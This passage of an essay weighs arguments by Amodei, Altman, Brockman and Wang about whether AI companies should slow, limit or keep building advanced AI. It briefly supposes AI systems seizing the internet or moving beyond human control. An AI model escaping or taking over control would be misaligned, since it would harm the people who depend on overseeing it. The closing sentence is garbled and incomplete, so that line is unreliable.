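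The claim about logic applies to the companies here. Fear of a swarm that seizes the internet is reason enough for them to slow down, even without the promise of a wonderful future. But their case for not stopping depends on either that promise or a rival who cannot be stopped. By the earlier calculation, someone who faces a 10% risk of losing everything should go ahead only if a future with safe AI is at least 11% better than a future without it. Coxon put the risk higher than 10%. Amodei hopes that careful work will reduce the risk, and expects benefits large enough to meet the condition easily.

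### The future the companies want

Amodei trained as a biologist and moved to AI because he thought it would be the quickest route to new treatments. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In September he predicted cures, abundance and "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". In November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, he said that Anthropic remained committed to a future of abundance, empowerment and scientific miracles, and that reaching it would take extraordinary care.

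The claim about motives is true of Amodei, and he would probably not deny it. It fits him better than it does most of the people who signed the 2023 letter or marched with PauseAI. Yudkowsky wants a stranger future than Amodei does, but he would wait decades for it. DAIR linked the letter to a vision of posthumans and space colonies. Amodei's essays on pacing include neither, and describe a utopia of healthy, prosperous people living in democracies with a great deal of AI. The companies also have a financial motive that the earlier campaigners lacked, because they sell AI and their revenue depends on other people building it into their work.

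Amodei writes that in his early years in the field, the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". His essays are almost entirely about how to build it. He says that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate. This may be more than the critics at DAIR would expect from a company, but the public would be deliberating about how to use systems that Anthropic was already building.

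OpenAI came closer to addressing where AI development should lead. Altman and Brockman accept that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Elmore and De Simone make the same objection to superintelligence. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control over humanity's future, and that society must decide how far machines should exceed people. OpenAI has also stated that automating everything is not the future it wants, so its answer to the Future of Life Institute's old question about automating all jobs is no, at least in principle. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that limits did not naturally excite him.

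But OpenAI would limit how intelligent AI becomes, not how widely people use it. In the same essay, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A society could stay below all their thresholds and still have AI in every classroom, court and office. They don't say which kinds of work they would leave to people, or who would stop a customer from automating that work.

Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired in 2025 to lead its Superintelligence Labs, has called for rethinking whether superintelligence is inevitable. Coming from him, this is a notable change from the view Amodei expressed in January. If superintelligence is avoidable, companies can't justify building it by saying that someone else certainly will, so they have to argue that it is worth having. Amodei has begun to make that argument by pointing to cures and abundance. His argument would be easier to assess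 if he separated the benefits that need systems far beyond human ability from those that narrower tools could provide, as Aguirre tried to do.

As for the claim about effect, company heads have more power than any campaign group to decide what people argue about. In the autumn of 2026, governments, investors and safety experts were all discussing how many weeks or months a developer should wait. None of Amodei's five principles or OpenAI's two deals with people who would rather not have AI in their school or workplace.
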